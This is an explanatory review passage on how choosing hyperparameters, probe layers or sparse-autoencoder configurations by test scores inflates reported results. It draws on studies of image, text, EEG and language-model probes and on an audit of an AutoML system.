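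1. Draw a training set at random from a pool of labelled examples, with replacement. Split the examples that were never drawn into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations and train one model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both sets.
4. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score. The difference between their test scores is the selection gap.

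The experiment included 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. Each run trained 30 models, for a total of 8 × 30 × 30 × 5 = 36,000. Within each run, both selection rules chose from the same 30 models, so only the rule differed.

Two of the benchmarks were MNIST-1D, a small artificial task, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The other three came from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. In RTE the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For the language tasks, Fregonara and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained models such as BERT. The configurations differed in learning rate, weight decay, random seed and a few other settings.

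The table gives averages over the eight architectures, in accuracy points. The last column is the bound τ√(2 ln K) from the previous section, with K = 30 and the standard error of a single test score in place of τ.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Selection gap | Run-to-run standard deviation | Ratio | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 0.52 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
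| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 0.80 | 5.4 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 0.96 | 3.5 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 2.3 |

The gap was positive on average for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. It was largest on the smallest test set and smallest on the largest one, as the theory predicts. It was only between a fifth and a little over a third of the bound, because the models in a run share their test examples and some random configurations are plainly bad.

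Both rules gave the same test score in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, 41% of the MNIST-1D runs and 13% of the MRPC runs, nearly always because they selected the same model.

### Luck or a better configuration

The gap between test-selected and validation-selected scores can reflect both luck on the test sample and a worse configuration chosen on validation data. In this experiment, the validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same random split, so selecting on either must yield equally good configurations on average. The whole average gap is therefore optimism in the test-selected score.

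Fregonara and colleagues support this with a check in which they scored the configurations chosen on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images. The validation-selected configurations averaged 86.16% and the test-selected ones 86.12%, so the advantage of selecting on test data had disappeared. Selecting on CIFAR-10.1 gave 86.55%, a gap of about 0.4 points. This is about three times the original gap, which is roughly what a smaller and harder test set would produce.

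Even when both rules choose equally well, both can choose badly if data are scarce. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections. In about 60% of runs, the configuration with the best validation score at the end was no worse on test data than any earlier leader of the same search. In about 10%, it was worse than the first configuration tried, so tuning had done harm. These shares exclude runs where tuning never improved the test score by at least 0.001. They also vary widely between collections, from almost no such losses in one to losses in more than half of the runs in others. A baseline tuned on a small validation set can therefore be weaker on test data than it needed to be, which makes a new method's gain over it look larger.

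### Is the gap small?

Fregonara and colleagues call the gap small because it was below the run-to-run standard deviation for 35 of the 40 combinations. This is fair for a single experiment, because a different split of the data would typically change the score more than switching the selection rule did.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces noise but not bias. The mean of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, so a gap of half a standard deviation is nearly three standard errors. Repeating a lopsided comparison 30 times therefore gives a precise but biased estimate. This is why the size of the gap relative to the claimed gain matters more than its size relative to the noise, and 1.8 points on RTE would be a respectable improvement in many papers.

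### One test-selected model, or eight

For the ranking experiment, Fregonara and colleagues averaged each architecture's accuracy over its 30 runs. They then ranked the models using the test-selected score for one model at a time and validation-selected scores for the other seven. This moved 18 of the 40 models up by one or two places. On three of the five benchmarks (MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC), the second-best model took first place, so researchers who tuned only their own method on the test set could have claimed a new leader there.

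When all eight models were selected on test data, only 2 of the 40 scores moved above another model's, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. In both cases, the two models were adjacent in the ranking and their average scores differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The best model stayed the same on every benchmark. Test selection raised all the scores by similar amounts, so most of the bias cancelled in the comparison.

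The cancellation was not perfect. On RTE, test selection added 2.81 points to the weakest model, DistilBERT, and 1.26 to the strongest, RoBERTa, which shrank RoBERTa's lead from 14.6 points to 13.0. RoBERTa was still clearly ahead, but if the two models had been a point apart, the same uneven increase could have reversed their order.

Averaging over 30 runs also hides changes in ranking within single runs, and most papers report something closer to a single run. Selecting every model on test data reversed an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models within a run, depending on the benchmark. Switching to another run, with every model selected on validation data, reversed 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. Test selection therefore changed the order less than a new data split did, but more than "2 of 40" suggests.

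All eight models in this experiment had the same search budget and, on each benchmark, the same ranges of settings. The reassuring result depends on this equal treatment, so it gives no evidence about comparing a new method tuned over 320 configurations with a baseline tuned over 32, even if both are selected on test data. The architectures were also established ones that Fregonara and colleagues had not designed. Someone who invents a method while watching its test scores makes many more choices than the 30 in a logged search.

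The paper lists further limits. Random search doesn't use earlier results to pick the next configuration. A search that does, or a person adjusting settings by hand, could overfit the test set more. The experiments cover only image and text classification, and regression may behave worse. Thirty runs is the minimum for this kind of paired comparison, so the estimates for individual models are uncertain. On CIFAR-10 the models were so far apart that only one of the eight changed rank even with the unfair advantage, so the stable ranking there is weak evidence. Fregonara and colleagues tried a larger search for one MNIST-1D model, with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, and the gap stayed small relative to the noise.

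### One-sided selection on public leaderboards

On a crowded leaderboard, a small advantage that only one entrant has can produce a large jump in rank. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, using 22 public leaderboards for predicting how drug molecules behave in the body. They tuned their own models twice, first by cross-validation on the training data and then using the public test data.

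Models not tuned on the test set reached the top three on 2 leaderboards, while the test-tuned models did so on 10, including 5 first places. On one leaderboard, test tuning moved the model from 13th to first. Even a modest improvement could be enough for a high rank. On another leaderboard, test tuning cut the average error by 6%, which put the model in second place.

These counts use the best rank among three stages of tuning, so even the honest models benefited slightly from the test set. Most of the team also works for a company that has its own models in this field. But the calculation is straightforward, and Koleiev and colleagues found a real case of the same error. A wrong function call had put some test molecules into the validation set used to tune one developer's two entries near the top of the leaderboards. After the correction, one entry fell from first to third and the other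 from second to eighth.

### The Orcetra audit

Comparisons with unequal selection are often unequal in other ways too. Orcetra, the AutoML system that Zhang and Zhao built and audited, searches mostly at random until its time runs out. They compared it with two established AutoML systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. A test of Orcetra's wins and losses against FLAML gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁵.

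Two defects had produced much of this lead. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, while its rivals selected on training data. It also checked the clock only between candidates, so a slow model that began training after 59 seconds ran to completion. Its median time was 120 seconds, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and it took more than twice its limit on half of the datasets. The tiny p-value did not rule out these defects, because both favoured Orcetra on dataset after dataset and the test measures only how consistent the advantage is.

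A later run of the 131 regression datasets shows how a baseline's computing time can change a claimed gain. Zhang and Zhao had added a new step to Orcetra, and its wins rose from 70 to 91. But Orcetra's scores did not change on 117 of the datasets, and the new step was never the winning model. Orcetra won more often because FLAML and AutoGluon did worse. The machine was busier during the second run, and those two systems kept roughly to their time limits and so got less done, while Orcetra ran for longer.

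For the corrected comparison, Zhang and Zhao moved selection to a validation set, enforced the deadline from outside the program and gave each system the same number of processor cores. On the 143 randomly chosen datasets they re-ran, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, against 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon. In direct comparisons, its leads over FLAML (73 wins, 62 losses) and AutoGluon (68 wins, 62 losses) were not distinguishable from chance.

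### Three ways to score the same search

To separate the effect of the selection rule, Zhang and Zhao recorded both validation and test scores for the candidates in the corrected run. They could then score each search in three ways. They report these for 104 datasets, with the rivals' scores unchanged:

| Scoring | How it picks the model | Share of data used for training | Orcetra's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
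| A | best test score | 64% | 37.5% |
| B | best validation score | 64% | 32.7% |
| C | best validation score, then retrained | 80% | 40.4% |

A and B use the same candidates and the same training data, so the 4.8-point difference comes from the selection rule alone. C adds the validation data back to the training set once the choice is final, which makes it the fair way to compare Orcetra with its rivals, since they also train on the full 80%. Selecting on validation data and then retraining (C) won more often than selecting on the test set without retraining (A), so here the extra training data helped more than selecting on the test set.

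Zhang and Zhao attribute 4.8 points of the 25-point fall to the selection rule and most of the rest to unequal computing time. The 4.8-point figure comes from a clean design, but it represents only five of 104 datasets. It may also be too low for the original experiment, where Orcetra ran for longer and could try more candidates.

The second figure was obtained by subtraction. The re-run changed the time limit, the division of the processor and the number of candidates together, and the 25-point fall comes from 143 datasets instead of 104. Some separate evidence supports a role for computing time. On the 63 original datasets where Orcetra had taken no longer than either rival, it won 44.4%, not 57.1%. But those datasets were probably easier, and Orcetra was still well ahead on them. In an earlier test with a 30-second limit, however, Orcetra won 78.4% of the datasets even though its median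 time was almost equal to FLAML's. Computing time clearly mattered, but how much it contributed is much less certain than the paper's summary implies.

The measured bias in accuracy was small, averaging 0.27 points on the classification datasets against a bound of 1.30. Part of that difference arises because the bound compares the winner with an average candidate, while Zhang and Zhao compared it with the one that validation had picked. The bias was exactly zero on two thirds of the datasets but reached 3.25 points on one.

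Even a bias this small can affect the number of wins, because Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original classification results was only 0.10 points. At that margin, an occasional lucky test score decides who wins, and a count of wins treats a lead of 0.01 points the same as a lead of 5 points.

### From these experiments to probes

None of these experiments trained probes on frozen activations. Fregonara and colleagues retrained whole networks, and Orcetra used ordinary data tables. Koleiev and colleagues came closest by training a separate classifier on fixed numerical descriptions of molecules, but it was a set of decision trees and there was no layer to choose. Tuning on the test set inflates probe scores in the same way, because the effect depends only on picking the highest of several noisy scores, but its size in these experiments doesn't carry over directly.

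Some differences should make the gap smaller for probes. A logistic regression on fixed activations has a single best solution, so it lacks the variation between random seeds that affects a retrained network. The scores of neighbouring probe configurations are also highly correlated. But searching 1,280 configurations instead of 30 makes a high score by chance more likely. If all the configurations were equally good and their noise independent, this would raise the expected gap by about 60%.

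Test sets for probes can also be very small. Thirty equally good configurations would produce the 1.80-point gap on RTE if any two of them disagreed on about 8% of the 509 test examples. With a test set of only 152 examples, as in Wiryadi's study of insecure code, 30 probes would produce almost the same expected gap, about 1.7 points, even if any two disagreed on only 2% of the examples. An experimenter can count these disagreements for a particular probe search, which gives a better estimate than using a number from CIFAR-10.

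The stable rankings are the hardest result to apply to probe comparisons. Fregonara and colleagues gave each model the same search budget, averaged results over 30 runs, and compared models that were often several points apart. In a typical probe comparison, there is one test set, the new method has received more attention than its baselines, and the margin is perhaps one point. Fregonara and colleagues also drew validation and test data from the same pool, whereas researchers often test probes on conversations very different from the ones they used for tuning.

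## Measurements of how much choosing the layer on test data adds

A few studies have measured the effect on frozen activations directly by scoring the same probes under both selection rules. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) found the largest differences. EEG foundation models are networks pretrained on many recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the scalp. Choosing the probed layer by test score instead of validation score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. Studies of language models have mostly found much smaller effects, though some of them did not really measure layer selection.

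### Thirty-six comparisons on EEG models

Jeon and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks, once with pretrained weights and once with random ones, which makes 36 cells. In each cell, they trained a logistic regression at every probed stage of the frozen network (one model had twelve). They varied only the stage and kept pooling and penalty the same, so this design isolates layer selection.

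Write T(s) for the test score of the probe at stage s, and v for the stage with the highest validation score. Then

reported value = T(v)

lead over the output = T(v) − T(output stage),

and the selection gap is, as before, the highest T(s) minus T(v).

LuMamba, one of the pretrained models, was tested on APAVA, a benchmark for telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The stage just before the output had the highest AUROC on the test data, 0.981, compared with 0.975 for the output. The stage chosen on the validation data was much earlier and scored only 0.836 on the test data. The reported value is therefore 0.836, which is 0.139 below the output, and the selection gap is 0.145. If the stage had been chosen on the test data, the same probes would have put an inner stage 0.006 above the output.

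In 9 of the 36 cells, an inner stage was ahead of the output when the layer was chosen on test data, but more than 0.01 behind it when the layer was chosen on validation data. Choosing on test data could never have put the output ahead, because the output is one of the candidates. A layer sweep selected on test data is therefore evidence that inner layers are better only if their lead is larger than selection could produce.

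In 11 cells, an earlier stage still led the output by more than 0.01 when the stage was chosen on validation data. The largest lead was on Lee2019, a benchmark for telling which of two movements a person is imagining. An early stage of the researchers' own model scored 0.708 and the output scored 0.506, and both selection rules picked the same stage. The network with random weights had a lead of 0.183, close to the pretrained model's 0.202, so most of the lead comes from the architecture rather than pretraining.

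The average of 0.034 hides a big difference between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Test windows (5 seconds each) | People in the test set | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a (four imagined movements) | 1,152 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 (two imagined movements) | 2,600 | same people as in training | 0.011 | 0.041 |

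APAVA accounts for nearly three quarters of the total gap and for all six gaps above 0.05. The median gap over the 36 cells is 0.017, and ten cells have no gap. All twelve APAVA cells share the same four test subjects, so if those subjects happen to differ from the validation subjects, all twelve gaps are affected together. The APAVA average of 0.075 is therefore closer to one observation than to an average of twelve independent ones.

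The smaller gaps still matter where the probes barely beat guessing. On BCI IV 2a, the pretrained models' test-selected accuracy averaged 0.332, and guessing gives 0.25. Their average gap of 0.023 is more than a quarter of that 0.082 margin.

### The gain from pretraining

In the 36 cells, the selection gap averaged 0.047 for the pretrained networks and 0.021 for the random ones. Choosing the stage on test data for both therefore adds about 0.026 to the average advantage of pretraining, even though each pretrained network and its random twin have the same stages to choose from.

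When the layer was chosen on test data, LaBraM, another of the models, scored 0.989 on APAVA with pretrained weights and 0.852 with random ones, a gain of 0.137. When the layer was chosen on validation data, the pretrained score was 0.808, and two random initialisations scored 0.857 and 0.741. The gain is then either −0.049 or +0.067, depending on which initialisation is the baseline.

Selecting on validation data removes the optimistic bias, but the results are very noisy on a dataset this small. For a third model, LUNA, two runs of the validation-selected comparison on APAVA gave pretraining gains of 0.011 and 0.104, because several stages had nearly equal validation scores and the two runs picked different ones. Jeon and colleagues adopted the validation rule only after seeing their first results and describe the study as exploratory.

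### Smaller effects in language models

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, come closest to repeating the measurement on language models. They trained probes to read properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from the activations of 16 models. There were eleven tasks with about 800 examples each, and 12 evenly spaced layers per model. They split the words into three folds and did the following:

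1. For each fold, train a probe at every layer on the other two folds and score it on the fold left out.
2. To report a score for one fold, choose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two.
3. Average the three scores obtained this way, and compare the result with the accuracy at the best layer overall.

Choosing the best layer overall added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. These gains are small compared with the effects the paper studies. For instance, asking a model for a word's last letter raised probe accuracy at the end of the prompt by 0.24 on average, compared with a sentence that contained no request.

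Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is not quite complete. With folds A, B and C, the layer used for A depends on scores on B and C, but the probe scored on B was trained on A and C, and the probe scored on C was trained on A and B. Labels from A therefore have some influence on the layer used for A, which full nesting would have prevented. This influence probably makes the held-out scores slightly too high and the measured gap slightly too small.

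They also checked whether layer selection could have produced part of the paper's main finding, that one signal grows with model size. An earlier version of their analysis probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models, which tend to be larger, more layers to choose from. When they probed 12 layers in every model instead, the gap did not tend to increase with depth, and the probe accuracies changed by at most 0.021 from the earlier version.

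The evidence in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is weaker than it looks. Its probes detect whether an answer is correct, and reach AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 at the best layer of each of 11 models. The paper reports that nested cross-validation over layers and dimensions showed negligible bias (+0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large).

But the appendix lists only one searched setting, the number of dimensions. Before classifying, Cho and colleagues use partial least squares to compress each activation vector to a few dimensions that vary strongly with the label. The nested procedure chose between 1 and 16 dimensions, while the score it was compared with always used 8. Neither score was the best of several test scores, so the difference between them is not a selection gap, which could not be negative in any case.

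The −0.026 arises because eight directions was a poor setting for GPT-2-Large, so the nested procedure scored higher. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores 0.786 with five directions and 0.761 with eight. The comparison shows how much score is lost by leaving the number of directions untuned, but it doesn't measure how much picking the best of up to 48 layers adds to the headline scores.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, offers an indirect argument that layer selection matters little. The study trains probes to predict how badly a model will do on the next token. It scores them by partial rank correlation, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector. The scores of each model's three best layers were within 0.015 of one another, and within 0.001 in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen 2.5 14B. These are differences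 in correlation, so they can't be compared directly with differences in AUROC.

Carmichael treats this narrow range among the top three scores as a limit on the optimism from selection, but all three may be lucky. If 32 layers were equally good and had independent noise, the best score would be about 2.1 standard deviations too high on average, and the third best about 1.4. The gap of 0.7 would be only a third of the best score's actual optimism. A narrow range shows only that choosing another of the leading layers would hardly change the reported score.

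A more direct check used separate test data, since the study had chosen the layers and reported the main results on validation data. Across 12 models, the two sets of scores differed by 4.3% on average, and nine of the 12 were lower on the test data. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236. Layer selection doesn't explain all of these differences, because they also include ordinary variation between texts, and the test scores averaged three probe seeds instead of seven.

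### The winning layer is less stable than its score

A layer can win by luck without changing the score much. The 50 random splits in Di Cicco's code-correctness study show this:

| Layer | Times chosen | Cross-validated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 13 | 0.877 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.878 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.876 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.876 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.877 |
| 34 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.873 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.873 |

Layer 30 won most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. The best and worst layers are only 0.005 apart on average (last column), so small changes in the data decide which layer wins. The result supports the claim that late layers contain information about whether the code will be correct, but not that this information peaks at layer 30.

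Carmichael's results contain the same pattern. In the smallest GPT-2, the best layer was layer 8 in the main experiment (score 0.288) and layer 11 in an experiment with more seeds (0.282). In two Llama models with hardly any signal, the "best" layers were the first and second, because some layer has to have the highest score.

### Why APAVA is so different

The number of candidates explains little of the spread in these results. Jeon and colleagues probed the same stages of the same networks on all three benchmarks, yet the average gap was seven times larger on APAVA than on Lee2019. Going from 12 equally good candidates to 32 would increase the amount by which chance is expected to inflate the best score by only about a quarter.

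Test-set size explains more of the difference, but not all of it. Lee2019 has 16 times as many test windows as APAVA, which should make the noise about four times smaller if the windows are independent. They are far from independent, and even a factor of four would fall short of the factor of seven.

In APAVA, every window from one subject has the same diagnosis, so the test set has 159 windows but only four independent labels. Suppose two of the four subjects are patients and two are healthy, which gives four patient–healthy pairs. A stage that scores all of one healthy subject's windows above all of one patient's loses 0.25 of AUROC. A peculiarity in one subject's recording can therefore change the score far more than it could if the 159 windows were independent, and it can do so at one stage but not at another.

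BCI IV 2a has even fewer test subjects, but each of them imagines all four movements. One person's peculiarities therefore affect windows of every class and change the ranking of the stages much less. The gaps are probably also small because accuracy on this benchmark is low, and stages that all perform close to chance cannot differ by much.

Datasets for probing language models can have the same weakness as APAVA. If the label depends on the scenario, a deception benchmark with 2,000 transcripts from five scenarios has roughly five independent examples. Anyone estimating the selection gap by drawing new test sets at random should draw whole scenarios or people instead of single transcripts or windows.

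When neighbouring layers are almost equally good, as with Di Cicco's probes, choosing the wrong one barely affects performance. But choosing the layer on test data can still inflate the reported score through luck. Each of Di Cicco's test sets held about 89 tasks. If each layer's score had independent noise of 0.01 on such a set, the best of eight equally good layers would score 0.014 too high on average, nearly three times the true difference between Di Cicco's best and worst layers. The inflation is small only if the layers also make the same mistakes. In a language model they often do, because each layer adds a modest update to the previous layer's activations.

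### Choosing a layer without labels

A rule that chooses the layer without using labels cannot overfit to them. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule, FEPoID ("first effective peak of intrinsic dimension"), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activation vectors vary. To estimate it at one layer, they divide each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a space with many dimensions, the two distances tend to be almost equal, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

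The rule then picks the first layer where this dimension peaks. It skips a peak if the dimension climbs steadily to a higher value over the next few layers (seven for most of the models). Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, and that a later, often higher peak reflects the surface details needed to predict the next word.

They compared FEPoID with several other rules, including the usual one of taking the layer whose probe has the lowest validation loss. The probes were small neural networks that detect false answers or unfaithful summaries. Average test AUROCs were:

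| Model and task | FEPoID | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, five question-answering datasets | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, five question-answering datasets | 0.853 | 0.846 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, two summarisation datasets | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, two summarisation datasets | 0.771 | 0.712 |

So a rule that used no labels did at least as well here as one that used 800 to 1,000 labelled validation examples. It did slightly worse on the smallest model tested, LLaMA-3.2-1B (0.706 against 0.711 on question answering). The rule also has a setting, the number of layers to look ahead, which was three for that model and seven for the others. Choosing this number by test AUROC would reintroduce the selection bias.

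Wang and colleagues plot the gap in score to the best layer on the test data, and FEPoID's gap is usually small. Their tables also set a minimum for that gap, because the best layer must score at least as high as the layer any rule picks. In eight of the table's ten question-answering comparisons, FEPoID had the highest score or tied for it. It fell short by 0.003 in one of the remaining two and by 0.034 in the other, LLaMA on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The choice of token mattered more than these gaps. Reading the activations at the end of the answer's first sentence, instead of at its last token, raised FEPoID's average on LLaMA from 0.725 to 0.875.

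The same calculation gives a minimum for the selection gap when the layer is chosen on validation data, as is usual. On the ten question-answering comparisons, the gap averages at least 0.008, in line with the small effects Acharya and colleagues found. But for Mistral on the news-summary dataset CNN/Daily Mail, the layer with the lowest validation loss scored 0.694 and FEPoID's layer scored 0.761, so the gap is at least 0.068.

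That test set has 10,000 examples, so luck can explain very little of the difference. The validation rule selected a layer that really was worse, possibly because loss penalises poor calibration, which AUROC ignores. A new probe could beat this validation-selected baseline by nearly seven points even though the old probe would have done as well at another layer.

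## Sparse autoencoder probes as a case study

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether probes work better on these lists, and their answers have depended heavily on which baselines they used and which data they used to choose configurations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. More than once, an early advantage for the SAE probes disappeared when they selected on validation data or built a stronger baseline.

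### How an SAE probe works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a vector z of latents (also called features), and a decoder, which computes an approximate copy of h as b + Dz. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a common training objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z).

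The first term penalises a poor copy, and Ω(z) penalises active latents. Training needs no labels. The SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active on a token. Kantamneni and colleagues used ready-made SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-9B, with widths from 16,000 to a million.

Many latents respond to a recognisable concept. One latent in Gemma-2-9B, for example, fires on mentions of living rooms. If the property of interest has a latent of its own, a probe can learn a few weights instead of thousands, which should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes like this:

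1. Run the model on every training text and save one layer's activations at the last token.
2. Pass them through the SAE's encoder.
3. For each latent, take its average over the positive examples and its average over the negative ones, and compute the absolute difference.
4. Keep the k latents with the largest differences (k was 16 or 128).
5. Train a logistic regression on those k latents, with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

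Steps 3 and 4 use the labels, so they are part of training. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents, and each has a 50% chance of firing on each of 12 labelled examples. The chance that a given latent matches all 12 labels, or reverses all 12, is 2/2¹², so about 64 latents would separate the classes perfectly by luck. Such matches are rarer in practice because real latents fire less often. But an experimenter who picks the latents before cross-validating can still get an excellent score even if no latent is related to the labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by repeating the choice of latents within each of the five training folds.

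### The quiver of arrows

Each of the 113 datasets poses a yes/no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues trained on up to 1,024 examples and tested on 1,945 on average. Five baseline methods used the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the few directions in which the activations vary most
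- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, a large set of decision trees
- a small neural network

Each baseline method had ten hyperparameter values, for a total of 50 configurations. The six SAE probes (three widths, each with two values of k) were tried with ten penalty strengths, for a total of 60 configurations, so the search budgets were close.

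Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already has the other methods. They call their test the quiver of arrows, where the arrows are the available methods. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. Then they added the SAE probes, picked again by validation AUROC, and recorded the test AUROC of the new choice:

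gain = test AUROC of the choice with SAE probes − test AUROC of the choice without them.

Here is an invented example with two baselines and two SAE probes.

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SAE probe, k = 16 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SAE probe, k = 128 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Without SAE probes, logistic regression has the best validation score, and it scores 0.90 on the test set. With SAE probes included, the SAE probe with k = 128 has the best validation score, but it scores 0.89 on the test set, so the gain is −0.01. An experimenter who took the best test score each time would compare 0.92 with 0.90 and report a gain of +0.02. This second method could never show a loss, even if the SAE probes were useless.

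With plentiful, balanced training data, an SAE probe was selected on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC fell slightly. The selected probe stayed the same on the other 99 datasets, so their test AUROC did not change. The average change over all 113 datasets is therefore about an eighth of the average over those 14.

Validation picked an SAE probe on 14 datasets. If all eleven methods had been equally good, with independent errors, it would have picked one on about 62. Even if the six SAE probes were so alike that they counted as one method, the expected number would be about 19. The SAE probes did somewhat worse in validation than expected under either assumption, so the slight loss is unlikely to come only from bad luck in choosing between equally good methods.

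### An early win that disappeared

Early in the project, the researchers took the maximum over test AUROCs, and SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they switched to choosing by validation AUROC, they could no longer reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better on a given dataset. They concluded that their earlier choices had probably been right by chance.

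Chance is the most likely explanation, but SAE probes could also be better on a few noisy datasets, with validation data too noisy to show which ones. If so, a developer still couldn't use that advantage without better labels, so the practical conclusion would be the same. But selecting probes on validation data would hide a real effect from researchers asking whether SAEs make some information easier to read. Testing on new data from the same datasets would distinguish the two explanations.

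### Four harder conditions

Since SAE probes had little reason to win with plenty of clean data, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried four conditions in which a good set of concepts might help:

| Condition | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples, in 19 steps |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped, in 11 steps |
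| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts, such as translations |

In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes to the quiver gave no meaningful average improvement at any step, although validation selected them for up to 40 datasets. In the last two, validation data is a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe fixed in advance. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions.

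The living-room latent shows one way an SAE probe can fail. It detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.999, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all.

### Pooling over tokens

All these probes used only the last token. An earlier study by Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token, by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling). When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their results for SAE probes improved sharply:

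| Comparison | SAE probes win |
|---|---|
| Last-token SAE probes against last-token baselines | 2.2% of datasets |
| Max-pooled SAE probes against last-token baselines | 19.6% |
| Both sides choose between last-token and pooled probes, baselines include attention pooling | 8.7% |

In the second row, only the SAE probe had access to the whole text. A fair baseline needs pooling too, but max-pooling works poorly on raw activations. A single latent often stands for one concept, so its highest value can show whether that concept appears in the text, whereas a single coordinate of a raw activation vector usually mixes many concepts. The researchers therefore gave the baseline attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token, and more than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared.

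The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. A change of five datasets is too small to estimate the effect of the better baseline precisely. The individual scores show how it works, though. These are the four datasets on which one of the max-pooled SAE probes gained most over the last-token baseline:

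| Dataset | Baseline, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Baseline, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive diseases in medical texts | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Sadness in tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |

On hate speech and sadness, the attention-pooled baseline overtakes the SAE probe. On happiness the two are level, and on digestive diseases the SAE probe still leads by three points. Access to more tokens explains most of the SAE probe's apparent advantage, but perhaps not all of it.

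The researchers also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent that fires on punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often in a space. Here too, an ordinary probe could have pointed them to the flaw. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE still had a practical advantage, since public tools for labelling latents already existed.

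### Choices that favoured one side

Because the study's conclusion is negative, the choices that matter most are those that could have held SAE probes back. Kantamneni and colleagues made one choice that instead favored SAE probes. They used test AUROC to select the SAEs and values of k, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data. They based the selection on averages over all 113 datasets, which leaves little room for luck. If each configuration had individual noise of 0.006 per dataset, the noise of its average would be about 0.0006. The SAE probes still lost, despite any remaining advantage from this selection.

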